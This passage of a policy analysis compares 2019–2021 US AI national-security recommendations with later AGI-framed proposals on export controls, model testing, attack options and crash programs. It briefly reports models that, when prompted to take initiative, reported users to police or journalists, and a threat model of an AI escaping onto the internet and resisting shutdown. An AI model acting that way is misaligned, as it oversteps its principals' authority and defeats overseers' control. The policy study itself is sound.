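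The difference between the groups is more reliable than the total. Seven of the nine protection proposals have a precedent, compared with two of the other six. SCSP mostly adopted the commission's ideas about keeping technology away from rivals and added its own about building AGI and attacking AGI built by others. The additions are also bigger commitments. Each proposal counts equally in the table, but a computing cluster led by a general would cost far more and change more people's jobs than a sentence about research security.

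The change in the balance between building and protecting is harder to judge. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* calls America's ability to out-innovate competitors the "dominant component" of any strategy for technology leadership, and it comes after the chapters on talent, research and chips. Nine of SCSP's fifteen items are about protection, but most of those nine are a sentence long and they come after the items on organisation and money, so the count exaggerates the shift towards protection.

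The coding likely has errors in both directions. Some of the "new" proposals may have a precedent in one of the commission's blueprints, because it is easier to find a match than to prove that none exists in so long a report. "Kept" can overstate how much of a proposal survived, because none of the six codes covers a proposal that has lost detail. The commission wrote yearly appropriations and a draft executive order, while SCSP wrote a sentence or two on most items.

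### The strategists in the vice president's office

SCSP proposed that "a small elite team of technology strategists" report to the vice president's office and work full-time on the technologies that AGI depends on, such as energy, networks, data centers and advanced computing. Like SCSP, the commission had put its Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president and wanted the United States to win what it called the "associated technologies competitions". SCSP used almost the same phrase, so its staff very likely had the council in mind.

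But the team could not have done the council's work. The council would have brought cabinet secretaries together to settle disputes, and its strategy would have guided their budgets. The team had no members from the departments and no say over money. It looks more like the council's staff, which the commission's draft order put under the new assistant to the president. The proposal carries over an earlier recommendation if that staff is a fair match, but it has no real precedent and counts as new if the council's authority was the point.

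SCSP's plan resembled the arrangement that the commission had wanted to fix. The commissioners complained in 2021 that several White House bodies shared technology policy and left gaps between them, with "endless room for gadflies" to influence the president. SCSP suggested three more arrangements with separate reporting lines. An AI czar would oversee the computing cluster, the steering committee would answer to the president, and the strategists would answer to the vice president's office. SCSP did not explain how they would fit together. The plan could be defended as a way to move quickly, since the steering committee was meant to last only six months and SCSP modeled it on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists helped to create radar and the atomic bomb.

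SCSP's *Future Tech Transition* (2025), a memo from the same series, still asked the president to set up a White House Technology Competitiveness Council within his first 100 days. A footnote credits the idea to the NSCAI and notes that SCSP had repeated it in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023). The council's members would now be experts from government, industry and academia, which sounds more like the commission's outside advisory committee than its council of cabinet secretaries, and SCSP no longer mentioned the vice president as chair. The council would still write and carry out a national technology strategy.

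SCSP still proposed the council, the commission's most distinctive organisational proposal, under its original name in a memo that does not mention AGI. Someone who read only the AGI memo would conclude that SCSP had reduced the council to a small team.

### Threats from 2021, attack options from 2025

SCSP asked the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned into weapons against the United States. Its examples of threats that might require this were platforms for making biological weapons, autonomous systems for cyber attack, and autonomous propaganda aimed at Americans. It cited a page of the NSCAI's final report for these examples.

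The citation is fair on the threats. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists five dangers, and all three of SCSP's examples are close to something on that list. The commissioners expected AI to write a million individualised propaganda messages where older methods sent one message to a million people. They also expected it to automate cyber attacks and to help someone engineer a pathogen for lethality. The other two dangers were the harvesting of personal data and attacks on AI systems.

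The commission's remedies were nearly all defensive, though. Against propaganda, it proposed a round-the-clock operations center and research into detecting fake media. Against cyber attacks, it proposed AI-enabled defenses and a center where agencies and companies could plan together. Against biological threats, it proposed a broader National Biodefense Strategy. It used more aggressive language in a few places, proposing to fund research to "disrupt" propaganda campaigns and to keep cyber attackers "off balance". But disrupting a campaign is less than destroying the system that produces it, and SCSP's footnote could mislead a hurried reader into thinking the commission had endorsed attack options.

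The table codes the proposal as new because the NSCAI commissioners did not propose a standing set of options, run from the White House, for attacking another country's AI systems. They did expect warfare to pit algorithm against algorithm, and would presumably have supported the military disabling an enemy's AI during a war.

This new proposal does not seem to need AGI. It would still be sensible with "AGI" replaced by "AI", because a government could want options against an automated cyber weapon of ordinary ability. SCSP argued for acting early by pointing out that the government organised for cyber war too late, even though the Reagan administration was thinking about attack and defense in 1984. The proposal could have been in the commission's report. The AGI framing may have prompted SCSP to make it, by making the threats look nearer or larger.

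### Is AI a moonshot after all?

The NSCAI and SCSP seem to contradict each other most sharply on the space race. The NSCAI's commissioners had denied that the AI race is like the race to the moon, but SCSP recommended a series of parallel moonshots to acquire AGI platforms and applications for national security, and named the Manhattan Project as a model. SCSP complained that the Biden administration had preferred "pilot programs".

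The table marks no recommendation as "reversed" because the commissioners' remark described AI and did not recommend against moonshots. The remark did shape their recommendations, however. The commission recommended spreading research funding over at least six agencies, a range of technical approaches and several regions, which it called a portfolio approach, instead of concentrating the money on one goal. SCSP wanted government programs with a defined end product. This reversed the commission's view of what kind of race this is and led to the new proposals for a cluster and a steering committee.

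The two bodies disagree less than their slogans suggest. The commissioners had used the space race to argue for more spending and training, though without a single goal like the moon landing. They noted that federal spending on research and development rose from 0.72 percent of GDP in 1953 to 1.3 percent in 1957, the year of Sputnik, and peaked at 1.86 percent in 1964. By 2017 it had fallen to 0.61 percent. They also proposed a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the law Congress passed in 1958 in response to Sputnik. In its memo on future technologies, SCSP similarly asked for a national mobilisation like that of the Space Race, again with no mention of AGI.

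SCSP also agreed with the NSCAI that the comparison with the space race breaks down, though for a different reason. Its staff argued that AGI, unlike a rocket program, is "not a pure hardware game", so the government could afford several moonshots at once and would be more likely to succeed if they were diverse. Two months earlier, the USCC had asked for a single Manhattan Project-like program. SCSP's preference for several paths loosely resembles the NSCAI's worry that AI research was narrowing.

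SCSP used the word "moonshot" before the AGI memo. In a September 2024 white paper on research funding, SCSP (2024) called for "moonshot" goals in non-defense AI research and complained that spending was far below the commission's $32 billion. This is weak evidence that moonshots came before the AGI framing, because Bajraktari published his essay on an "AGI presidency" at the end of the same month, and the two ideas may have developed together.

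The commission wanted the government to fund a field of research and be a good customer for the results. SCSP gave the government a specific goal, acquiring AGI, with a cluster on a military base so that agencies would have ready access. But SCSP defined AGI by levels. It wrote that the "virtuoso" level had not arrived yet, but never specified which level its moonshots were supposed to reach, so an administration could not have known when it had succeeded.

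SCSP is just as vague about cost. It wanted to "completely support" a series of Manhattan-like programs, but it also described its plans as affordable, cost-effective and conservative, and it put no price on any of them. The commission's 2026 target for non-defense AI research was sixteen times its figure for 2022. SCSP's memo on future technologies asked for 50 percent more over five years for AI in science. That is a narrower category, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that SCSP wanted to spend more than the commission did. The funding proposal is coded "enlarged" because of its wider scope and the word "completely".

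The moonshots are only a second-order change on Peter Hall's scale, because the NSCAI and SCSP shared the goal of keeping the United States ahead of China. SCSP's language is more warlike, with objectives such as "U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency", but the NSCAI also treated China as the rival in 2021.

### Questions that SCSP left open

In three of its nine protection proposals, SCSP asked the government to make a decision but didn't recommend one. It asked the government to resolve the debate over open-source models, to set clear guidelines for protecting model weights, and, in a proposal titled "The Nationalization Issue", to clarify the roles of government and companies. These proposals are hard to code because a proposal with little content can match almost anything on the same subject.

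The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said it was "not calling for a state-directed economy", a five-year plan or anything like China's fusion of military and civilian industry. In its January 2021 draft, it wanted most AI progress to stay with companies and universities but argued that a fully distributed approach would lose to China, so it proposed a "hybrid approach". The commissioners listed how to shape private work for national security without stifling it as one of the hard questions, and SCSP calls for nearly the same balance in its sentence on nationalisation.

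The table codes the proposal as kept because the wording is similar, but the title gives it a different emphasis. In 2021 nobody had much reason to ask whether the government should take over the companies that made image-recognition software. By 2025 some people expected a handful of companies to build the most powerful technology in the world. SCSP reopened a question that its predecessor had treated as settled, and if that counts as a new proposal, this case belongs in the other column.

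The commission partly addressed the security of model weights. It listed theft among the ways of attacking AI systems, and it cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Its main response, a National AI Assurance Framework, would have helped government agencies work out how their systems might be attacked, but it did not cover companies' models. This was sensible in 2021, because few private models were valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to target in the way that SCSP feared.

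The clearest difference is on open-source models. The commissioners observed in the same draft that public tools and cheap cloud computing were putting AI within reach of non-experts around the world. They saw both opportunity and danger in this, and expected AI-enabled weapons and malware to spread. They wanted the government to release large open data sets of its own. SCSP wanted the government to decide whether a developer should be free to publish a powerful model, a question the commissioners did not raise.

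### One memo in a series

The AGI memo is short, which limits how much of the commission's program reappears in it. The executive summary of the commission's final report groups its recommendations under fifteen headings. By the table's matches, six of them (40 percent) have a counterpart in the AGI memo: emerging threats, White House organisation, innovation, intellectual property, technology protection, and the international order. The other nine are future warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, digital talent in government, confidence in AI systems, democratic values, the global competition for talent, chips, and associated technologies.

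Six of the nine missing headings have a memo or podcast episode on the same subject. SCSP's podcast *Memos to the President* (2025), which ran alongside the memos, covered AGI on January 10, then future technologies, intelligence, defense and AI governance by the end of the month. Episodes on quantum computing, advanced networks, microelectronics and talent followed in February and March.

The memos are more informative than the episode titles. SCSP's *Defense Transition* (2025) covers innovation and lethality in the armed forces, particularly against China's military, and includes leading in AI among its objectives. SCSP's *Memorandum to President Trump on Talent* aims to build a skilled technology workforce in the public sector, much as the commission had wanted in 2021. The three remaining headings are autonomous weapons, confidence in AI and democratic values. SCSP's *Memorandum for President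 Trump on AI Governance* is close to the last two, with proposals to modernise federal oversight and protect the American people, but it also heavily emphasises streamlining regulation. These matches show only that SCSP was still interested in the topics, not that it made the same recommendations.

The companion memo on future technologies is also a useful control, since SCSP wrote it for the same president at about the same time but without the AGI framing. Four of the AGI memo's fifteen proposals have close counterparts in it: a body to run technology strategy, better research security, protection of intellectual property and stronger cybersecurity standards, though the companion memo applied those standards to critical infrastructure rather than AGI developers. It also proposed regional innovation zones, which resemble the commission's regional innovation clusters.

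All four of those related proposals had a precedent in 2021. None of the six proposals coded as new appears in the companion memo, although its staff did want public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, which is close to the bank's purpose. The two memos also had different subjects, so comparing them doesn't establish that the AGI framing produced the new proposals and nothing else. A memo about bioreactors, satellites and small reactors would probably not have included a plan to attack a rival's AI systems, whatever its writers believed about AGI.

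## Which long-standing proposals carried over into other AGI reports?

SCSP grew out of the NSCAI, so its staff were likely to reuse some of the commission's proposals whatever they thought about AGI. Writers at other research bodies had less reason to do so. Three proposals from 2018 to 2021 are specific enough to follow through their reports: limits on selling chip technology to China, testing AI systems before use, and faster adoption of AI by the government. (Hiring more technical staff into government also recurs, usually as part of adoption.)

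### Export controls: from chip-making machines to chips

In 2019 China depended heavily on imported chips and needed foreign machines to make its own. CNAS's *The American AI Century* (Rasser et al., 2019) recommended "broad restrictions" on selling those machines to China, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had about 90 percent of the market for the machines, and a single Dutch company supplied the ones that print the most advanced chips. The report recommended that controls on the chips themselves be "rare and targeted", aimed at Huawei and a handful of companies with links to the Chinese military.

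In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Carrick Flynn considered controls on AI software, algorithms, data sets, chips and chip-making equipment, and he put equipment first. His argument was mainly about the order of the controls. If the United States cut off chips while China could still buy the machines to make them, China would have both a reason and the means to build its own factories, and the controls would eventually erode the American advantage. Chips were therefore "not yet a promising target", in the words of CSET's summary, which implies that they could become one later.

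An analyst at another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, took a similar view in *AI Export Controls for National Security*, written while Mark Esper was defense secretary (2019–2020). The paper described equipment controls as perhaps the "best opportunity" to keep rivals from accelerating their AI work, because advances in AI came partly from more computing power. The NSCAI also singled out equipment in 2021, in a passage that the law firm MassPoint quotes. The main reason AGI writers later gave for restricting chips, that computing power drives progress in AI, was already familiar by then.

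Government policy then went further than the proposals. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a conference hosted by SCSP that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The NSCAI had asked for a lead of two generations 18 months earlier. In October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and the USCC's commissioners proposed their crash program two years later.

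The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped exports of AI computing power to most countries, but the Trump administration soon rescinded the caps. Chip controls were therefore existing policy by the time most AGI reports appeared, and people who wanted more of them only had to ask for an extension. Some writers on superintelligence borrowed the word "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy for keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors, whereas the 2019 proposals were about China.

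In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes advised policymakers to "Ensure U.S. resources and technology do not aid China's AI development." His recommendation is broader than that of Rasser and colleagues, who wanted to withhold one class of machine. It could cover investment and access to data centers as well as chips.

The proposal is coded "enlarged". On Peter Hall's scale, it is a large first-order change, because the instrument is still export control and the goal is still staying ahead of China. Flynn's "not yet" suggests that at least some of the earlier authors saw equipment and chips as two steps of one policy, though some readers might prefer "reversed", since a general ban on chip sales is close to the opposite of "rare and targeted" controls. The largest enlargement came in 2022, too early for the AGI reports to have caused it.

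*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a recent proposal from the conservative economic think tank American Compass, bases its argument on 25 years in which American companies moved into China, lost technology and then lost their lead to Chinese firms. It calls for a ban on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese entities, a bigger enforcement budget, compulsory checks on where controlled chips and machines are, and secure channels for reporting violations. A grievance about trade can therefore lead to a ban at least as strict as any in the AGI reports. AGI forecasts haven't settled the matter among specialists either. In September 2026, CNAS (2026) still introduced its experts' views by asking how, "or whether", to restrict China's access to chips and chip-making technology.

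### Testing: from military software to commercial models

Most of the earlier authors wanted tests for AI that the government would use itself or that a safety regulator would have to approve. The NSCAI titled a chapter of its final report "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems", meaning that a system's users should have good grounds for trusting it.

In 2019, Rasser and colleagues at CNAS proposed a permanent White House subcommittee on AI standards and measurement. It would develop tests and advise on which evaluations companies and universities could do reliably on their own. Government bodies would do the rest, such as evaluations of parts of telemedicine, medical devices and some functions of self-driving cars. They also noted that tests go out of date. Researchers had built a harder version of GLUE, a set of language tests, after AI systems reached the top of the original.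 The report suggested re-examining the government's methods at least every five years.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers (CNAS, November 2025), recommends that the government test the most capable commercial models, whether or not any agency plans to use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, would run the tests. The report shows how quickly these models improved on a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 36 percent in 2023, and its o1 model scored 77 percent the next year, passing human experts for the first time.

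CAISI's testers would look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In one existing test, a model troubleshoots problems in advanced virology experiments. GPT-4 Turbo beat 43 percent of expert virologists on it in 2023, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent in 2025. Most virologists surveyed had not expected a model to outperform a top team until after 2030.

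Egan and colleagues gave two reasons why the government should test the best models itself. It has classified information and weapons expertise that companies lack. Testing would also warn officials early, because cheaper, foreign and freely downloadable models tend to reach the same abilities soon afterwards. The government could use that time to strengthen its defenses against disease or cyber attack.

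The tests were voluntary in 2025, and cooperating could hurt a company. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that one of its models, if prompted to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Other developers' models turned out to do the same in some cases, but those developers had not disclosed it. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on weapons-related tests because of the legal and regulatory risk. Egan and colleagues therefore wanted officials to draft a plan for compulsory "testing for dangerous capabilities" to use if voluntary testing failed.

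They proposed $59.2 million a year for CAISI, which had received between $10 million and $20 million in fiscal year 2025. That is three to six times as much, but still less than the $88 million that Britain gave its own institute for 2026. As part of a plan for the automation of AI research, the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, later asked Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and have it advise senior officials directly.

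The testing proposal is coded "redirected". The 2019 subcommittee would have needed people who understood medical devices and road safety, while CAISI needs virologists, weapons specialists and hackers. The AGI framing had little to do with the change. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* does not use the term AGI in its executive summary or recommendations, and it bases its case for testing on what models could already do. IFP's version is closer to the AGI framing, since one definition of AGI is a system that greatly speeds up AI research, but the office and most of the work are the same.

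### Adoption: a proposal that survived among AGI sceptics

Getting the government to use AI was a central aim of the earlier defense reports and also an aim of the CNAS blueprint, whose recommendations included "Allocate funding for federal agencies to implement AI". The first Trump administration had told agencies to give AI priority in their budgets but had set no targets. Rasser and colleagues worried that agencies without new money would drop other important work or resort to "relabeling other ongoing projects as AI-related". They also wanted agencies to merge data centers, move to cloud services, hire faster and borrow experts from industry for short tours of duty. They backed a Pentagon advisory board's proposals for buying software more quickly, some of which Congress had put into that year's defense act.

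This proposal is hard to find in the later CNAS reports. Egan and colleagues remarked that much of the policy debate already dealt with adoption, and chose to write about risk instead. *Superpowers and AGI* makes nine recommendations, none of which is for agencies to use AI more. But adoption is important in Stokes's analysis. He argued that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would gain wealth or power from AGI only by using it for valuable tasks at lower cost than the alternatives.

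The fullest recent case for adoption comes from people who reject the idea of a race to AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticizes national security circles for imagining a sprint that the first country to introduce AGI will win within a few years. It expects "an AI diffusion marathon" instead, and mostly sets out a national strategy for spreading AI. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, made a related argument in a paper promoted in the RAND email newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*. Two of his five steps are building competence with AI in the public sector and pairing AI with reforms that cut bureaucracy. The others concern public understanding of AI, the information environment and access to opportunity.

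The adoption proposal is coded "enlarged" because its target has grown from federal agencies to all of society. Unlike chip controls, it grew in reports that dispute the AGI framing, so someone who read only reports with AGI in the title could easily conclude that defense experts had lost interest in adoption.

### CNAS in 2019, 2025 and 2026

CNAS has published on AI and national security both with and without the AGI framing, so its reports can be compared across the two. However, CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its publications represent only their authors. The three reports have different authors and subjects. Rasser and colleagues wrote a national strategy in 2019, Egan and colleagues wrote about managing risk in 2025, and Stokes wrote about rivalry with China in 2026. Differences between the reports therefore do not reflect anyone changing their mind.

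The 2019 blueprint has 25 recommendations in seven areas, from visas to chip factories. Rasser and colleagues wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $25 billion a year by 2025, five times the 2020 level. For comparison, they noted that the whole Manhattan Project had cost $23 billion in 2018 dollars. They were not proposing a crash program, though, and wanted to spread the money over about ten agencies.

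In 2025 Egan and colleagues considered what the government should do if AI caused or threatened serious harm. Besides testing, they recommended protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a working group of national security agencies, and regular reports to Congress. They also wanted contingency plans for risky scenarios, joint exercises with companies, and contact with other countries, "including adversaries", on how to respond to AI incidents in real time.

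Stokes, a former Obama administration official, defined AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. He assumed a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it would arrive, and asked how Washington and Beijing would behave in four phases: while both pursue it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do. His nine recommendations are coded below against the 2019 blueprint. As with SCSP's proposals, the codes are original to this reference and the doubtful ones are marked.

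| Recommendation in 2026 | Closest CNAS recommendation in 2019 | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance near-term and long-term AI bets | Basic research, and money for agencies to use AI | Kept (doubtful) | Both time spans in both reports, but only Stokes presents them as a balance |
| Keep US resources and technology from aiding China's AI | Controls on chip-making equipment | Enlarged | From one class of machine to any American help |
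| Open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China | Work with allies on norms for AI use | Enlarged | China joins the allies, and AGI joins the agenda |
| Track inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems | Permanent horizon scanning for AI | Redirected | Both guard against surprise, but analysts would measure different things |
| Run an exercise on stopping China from developing AGI | None | New | The 2019 authors wanted to slow China, not to intervene |
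| Prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first | None | New | The 2019 authors proposed only ways to stop theft by others |
| Limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure | Export controls and sanctions on surveillance technology | Redirected (doubtful) | Less about American firms' complicity, more about influence abroad |
| Offer AGI alternatives compatible with democracy | Lead on norms for AI use | New (doubtful) | Supplying systems is a different measure from setting norms |
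| Cushion AGI's effects on society | None | New | The 2019 training proposals were for supplying skilled workers |

Five of the nine 2026 recommendations (56 percent) have a precedent. Excluding the two doubtful precedents lowers the count to three (33 percent), while matching the proposal on democratic alternatives to the earlier one on norms raises it to six (67 percent). Only one recommendation is "kept", and it is a doubtful case, so there is very little relabelling in the strict sense. If each 2026 recommendation counts only its closest match, five of the 25 recommendations from 2019 reappear (20 percent). At most nine (36 percent) could have reappeared, because there are only nine 2026 recommendations.

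The idea of monitoring AI progress to avoid surprise predates 2023, although the phrase "inputs to AGI" can make it look like a product of the AGI framing. In 2019 Rasser and colleagues asked for a permanent group of officials, academics and company researchers to follow AI around the world and write classified and unclassified reports, so that no foreign breakthrough would take the government by surprise. Stokes had the same aim but was more specific about what to track. He wanted to follow the inputs to AGI, which presumably include chips and electricity, and the points at which leading systems pass important performance thresholds. That work requires engineers more than workshops about trends.

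Two more recommendations that seem new had already appeared in a 2025 report on managing the risks of AI in general, in which Egan and colleagues proposed talking to adversaries and rehearsing scenarios. Stokes gave both ideas a more confrontational purpose. His exercise would test when and how the United States might stop China from building AGI, whereas theirs would prepare officials and companies to contain an accident or attack. With 2025 as the starting point, his exercise could fairly be coded "redirected."

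The proposal to copy or steal a rival's AGI departs most clearly from the earlier recommendations. Rasser and colleagues devoted a section to preventing China from taking American technology, which US officials thought cost as much as $600 billion a year in stolen trade secrets. Their report never considered that the United States might one day be behind and want to steal. The proposal is not coded "reversed" because a country can guard its own secrets while stealing others'. It also depends heavily on AGI, since nobody in 2019 would have recommended stealing a narrow system such as a Chinese program for reading X-rays.

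Press coverage made Stokes's report sound more extreme than its recommendations. He explicitly declined to predict AGI, described missiles and bombs as the "most dangerous" option, after sabotage and cyber attack, and recommended the exercise rather than an attack. Readers of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* would have thought he considered AGI inevitable and favored air strikes. Still, the report did discuss bombing data centers, and the 2019 blueprint contains nothing similar.

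### RAND's no-regret steps

Some of the continuity in these reports may come from no-regret steps, which people would recommend with or without a forecast of AGI.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025) took up the idea of a national AI strategy in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They thought the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was wide-ranging but consisted of short- and medium-term steps, and that few people were working on a comprehensive national strategy. They surveyed existing AI strategy documents for lessons and identified the main difficulties in making such a strategy. They then outlined six simplified models of strategies a country might adopt, covering AI up to and including AGI and superintelligence. They concluded with several no-regret steps that could serve as the "initial foundations" of a strategy.

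Comparing six strategies allows a stricter check than a report with a single plan, because it separates steps that fit all six, which are good candidates for no-regret steps, from bets on one strategy. But surveying existing strategies also favors old ideas, since it mostly turns up steps that somebody has already proposed. Even if every no-regret step in such a paper had a precedent from before 2021, that would be weak evidence about the AGI framing, because the survey would have produced a similar result if nobody had written about AGI.

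Others at RAND have used the same reasoning without looking back at older proposals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) wanted the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They recommended making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and did not want to win the race or slow it down. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that leaders need to take practical steps now whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI. It also warns that some ideas that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight, so its no-regret steps need not be familiar ones.

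A 2025 commentary in The Dispatch, listed among CNAS's publications, similarly recommended humility, since "no one knows whether AGI is possible", and prudent steps in the meantime.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, presented IFP researchers' plan for automated AI research to a wider public. Its areas for action include technology for verifying international agreements and for helping society recover from AI-driven disruption, which few people would regret having. They also include extending the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks and gain leverage in negotiations. The "low-regret" label may be too generous here, because a policy that provokes China to build its own chip industry could be quite regrettable. Such a policy may still be right, but its supporters have to argue for it.

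### Sound advice or habit?

No-regret proposals are likely to carry over into AGI reports, but so are proposals that people repeat out of habit or because their jobs depend on them. It is therefore more useful to ask which proposals would be worth their cost both if AGI came soon and if it never came, and whether those are the ones that carried over.

Export controls are the most visible proposal to carry over, but they are a poor example of a no-regret step, meaning one that is safe under every forecast. Their drawbacks were known before the AGI framing. CNAS pointed out in 2019 that China's purchases of chip-making machines had paid for research at the companies that made them, and Flynn expected badly sequenced controls to speed up China's own industry. Whether the controls are worth these drawbacks depends a lot on when AGI arrives. If AGI is two years away, a delay for China might be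 decisive, and it would hardly matter that China made its own chips in fifteen years. If AGI is fifteen years away or impossible, the delay is worth less and the new Chinese industry matters more. Someone who supported the controls in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AGI may still be right today.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are perhaps the best argument that some of the continuity has a reason beyond habit. People who recommended equipment controls in 2019 had to weigh slow, uncertain benefits against a real cost to industry. The same controls look better if AGI is expected soon, so people who expect that have a new reason to recommend them, even if the wording of the recommendation never changes.

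Testing does much better by this standard. CAISI's proposed budget of $59.2 million a year is less than 0.25% of the $25 billion that CNAS's 2019 report called for in AI research funding. Testing a model that can help with virology would be useful whether or not the model ever becomes AGI. Compulsory testing would cost more, mainly for companies, which is probably why Egan and colleagues wanted to prepare for it without introducing it yet.

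Adoption should be the best no-regret step, since an agency that handles claims faster or repairs aircraft sooner benefits even if AI stops improving tomorrow. The benefit is smaller if much better systems are about to make the current ones obsolete, but trained staff and well-organised data would presumably still help. If the AGI writers had been choosing no-regret steps, one would expect adoption near the top of their lists. But CNAS dropped it from its recommendations, while RAND's sceptics of the AGI race took it up. Egan and colleagues had a good reason to omit it, since many others were already working on it, though the omission still does not fit well with the idea that proposals carried over because they were sound.

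Some no-regret steps are new. Stokes's exercise on stopping China from building AGI has no precedent in 2019, and it would take little more than some officials' time. If AGI never arrived, they would have wasted a few days, but they might have learned something about how the two governments would act in a crisis. Preparing to steal China's AGI is also new, but it would be useful only if AGI were possible, China built it first, and China's security were poor enough for the theft to succeed.

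## Which proposals appear only in the AGI reports?

In 2019 hardly anyone in defense policy worried that China might build a decisive technology before the United States did, which is probably why no one at CNAS proposed stealing one. New proposals tend to follow new worries, so this section covers the dangers described in the AGI reports before their remedies.

### RAND's five problems

The best-known list of dangers is Mitre and Predd's. Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

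He put the "wonder weapon" first among the problems, meaning a decisive military capability that appears suddenly and favors whoever gets it first. His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that one cyber attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back. This problem is new, because the NSCAI's commissioners had expected automated cyber attacks but came close to ruling out a single decisive breakthrough in their remark about the stealth bomber.

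A gradual shift in the balance of power is a much older concern. Mitre wrote that, judging by military history, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first, citing Michael Horowitz's 2010 book on how military power spreads. AGI might change whether forces can hide from sensors, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions. If "AGI" were replaced with "AI", the passage could come from almost any of the earlier reports, which recommended faster adoption for the same reason.

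Mitre's third worry was that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to people without training how to make a dangerous pathogen or computer virus. He conceded that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but thought that related technologies were making the building easier too. In 2021 the NSCAI had worried about AI-designed pathogens, and also about AI tools reaching non-experts, by which it meant people who knew little about AI. It did not combine these into Mitre's worry that AI could teach someone untrained in biology to make a pathogen, probably because no chatbot of the time could teach virology.

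The fourth problem is an AI that is independent enough to count as an actor in its own right. It might escape onto the internet, pursue aims its designers never intended and, at worst, resist being turned off. The NSCAI had asked for alignment research but did not list loss of control among its five emerging threats.

Mitre's last concern was instability. Nations and companies racing for AGI might start a conflict that none of them wanted. Mitre thought that what governments believed about a rival's progress could matter as much as the progress itself, so a war could begin over a technology that nobody had yet built. The NSCAI had wanted talks with Russia and China about AI and crisis stability, but it was mainly concerned with weapons that armies would field.

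One of the five problems is old, two extend earlier worries, and two (wonder weapons and independent AI) are largely new to this literature as problems for defense planners. In remarks summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, racing to get a wonder weapon first would add to the instability.

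The advice that went with the list was much more familiar. In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre asked the government to do three things. Officials should understand the current state of the technology, especially because companies, not the government, are building it. They should look for military uses and let operators experiment, with the computing power and networks they need. And they should prepare plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. The NSCAI had already asked for the first two at length. Only the contingency plans, especially the one for a loss of control, would have looked unusual in 2021.

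Other AGI writers went further. The table gives this reference's own grades for four of their proposals, using the same codes as before and Hall's orders of change. The reasons for each grade follow.

| Proposal | Closest proposal in the earlier reports | Code | What is new | Hall's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program to acquire AGI | Research money spread over many agencies; government as a good customer | New | The program, but not its purchasing tools | Second |
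| Deterrence by threatened sabotage | None | New | The instrument and part of the goal | Third (doubtful) |
| Protecting model weights from foreign states | Cybersecurity help for research institutions; assurance for government AI | Redirected (doubtful) | The object and the scale | First, or second if compulsory |
| Planning for loss of control | Off switches for military AI; alignment research | New (doubtful) | The object | Second, or third if a plan can stop the work |

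### The USCC's Manhattan Project

The USCC's top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a program to acquire AGI and give the executive branch what MeriTalk describes as broad, multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Under the same recommendation, the Pentagon would give AI projects a "DX" priority rating.

Congress usually provides money one year at a time, and a company will hesitate to build a data center for a government customer whose budget may be gone the next year. With a multiyear contract, the company can borrow against the government's commitment and build. The Pentagon already buys some ships and aircraft this way.

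The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require American suppliers to fill certain defense orders before those of their other customers. Most of these orders carry a "DO" rating, and the few with a "DX" rating come before even those. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains that the DX label marks programs with "the highest national priority". An AGI project with this rating could receive chips, transformers or cooling equipment before a commercial cloud company could. The rating only helps when there is a shortage, and it would not bind factories in Taiwan, which make most advanced chips.

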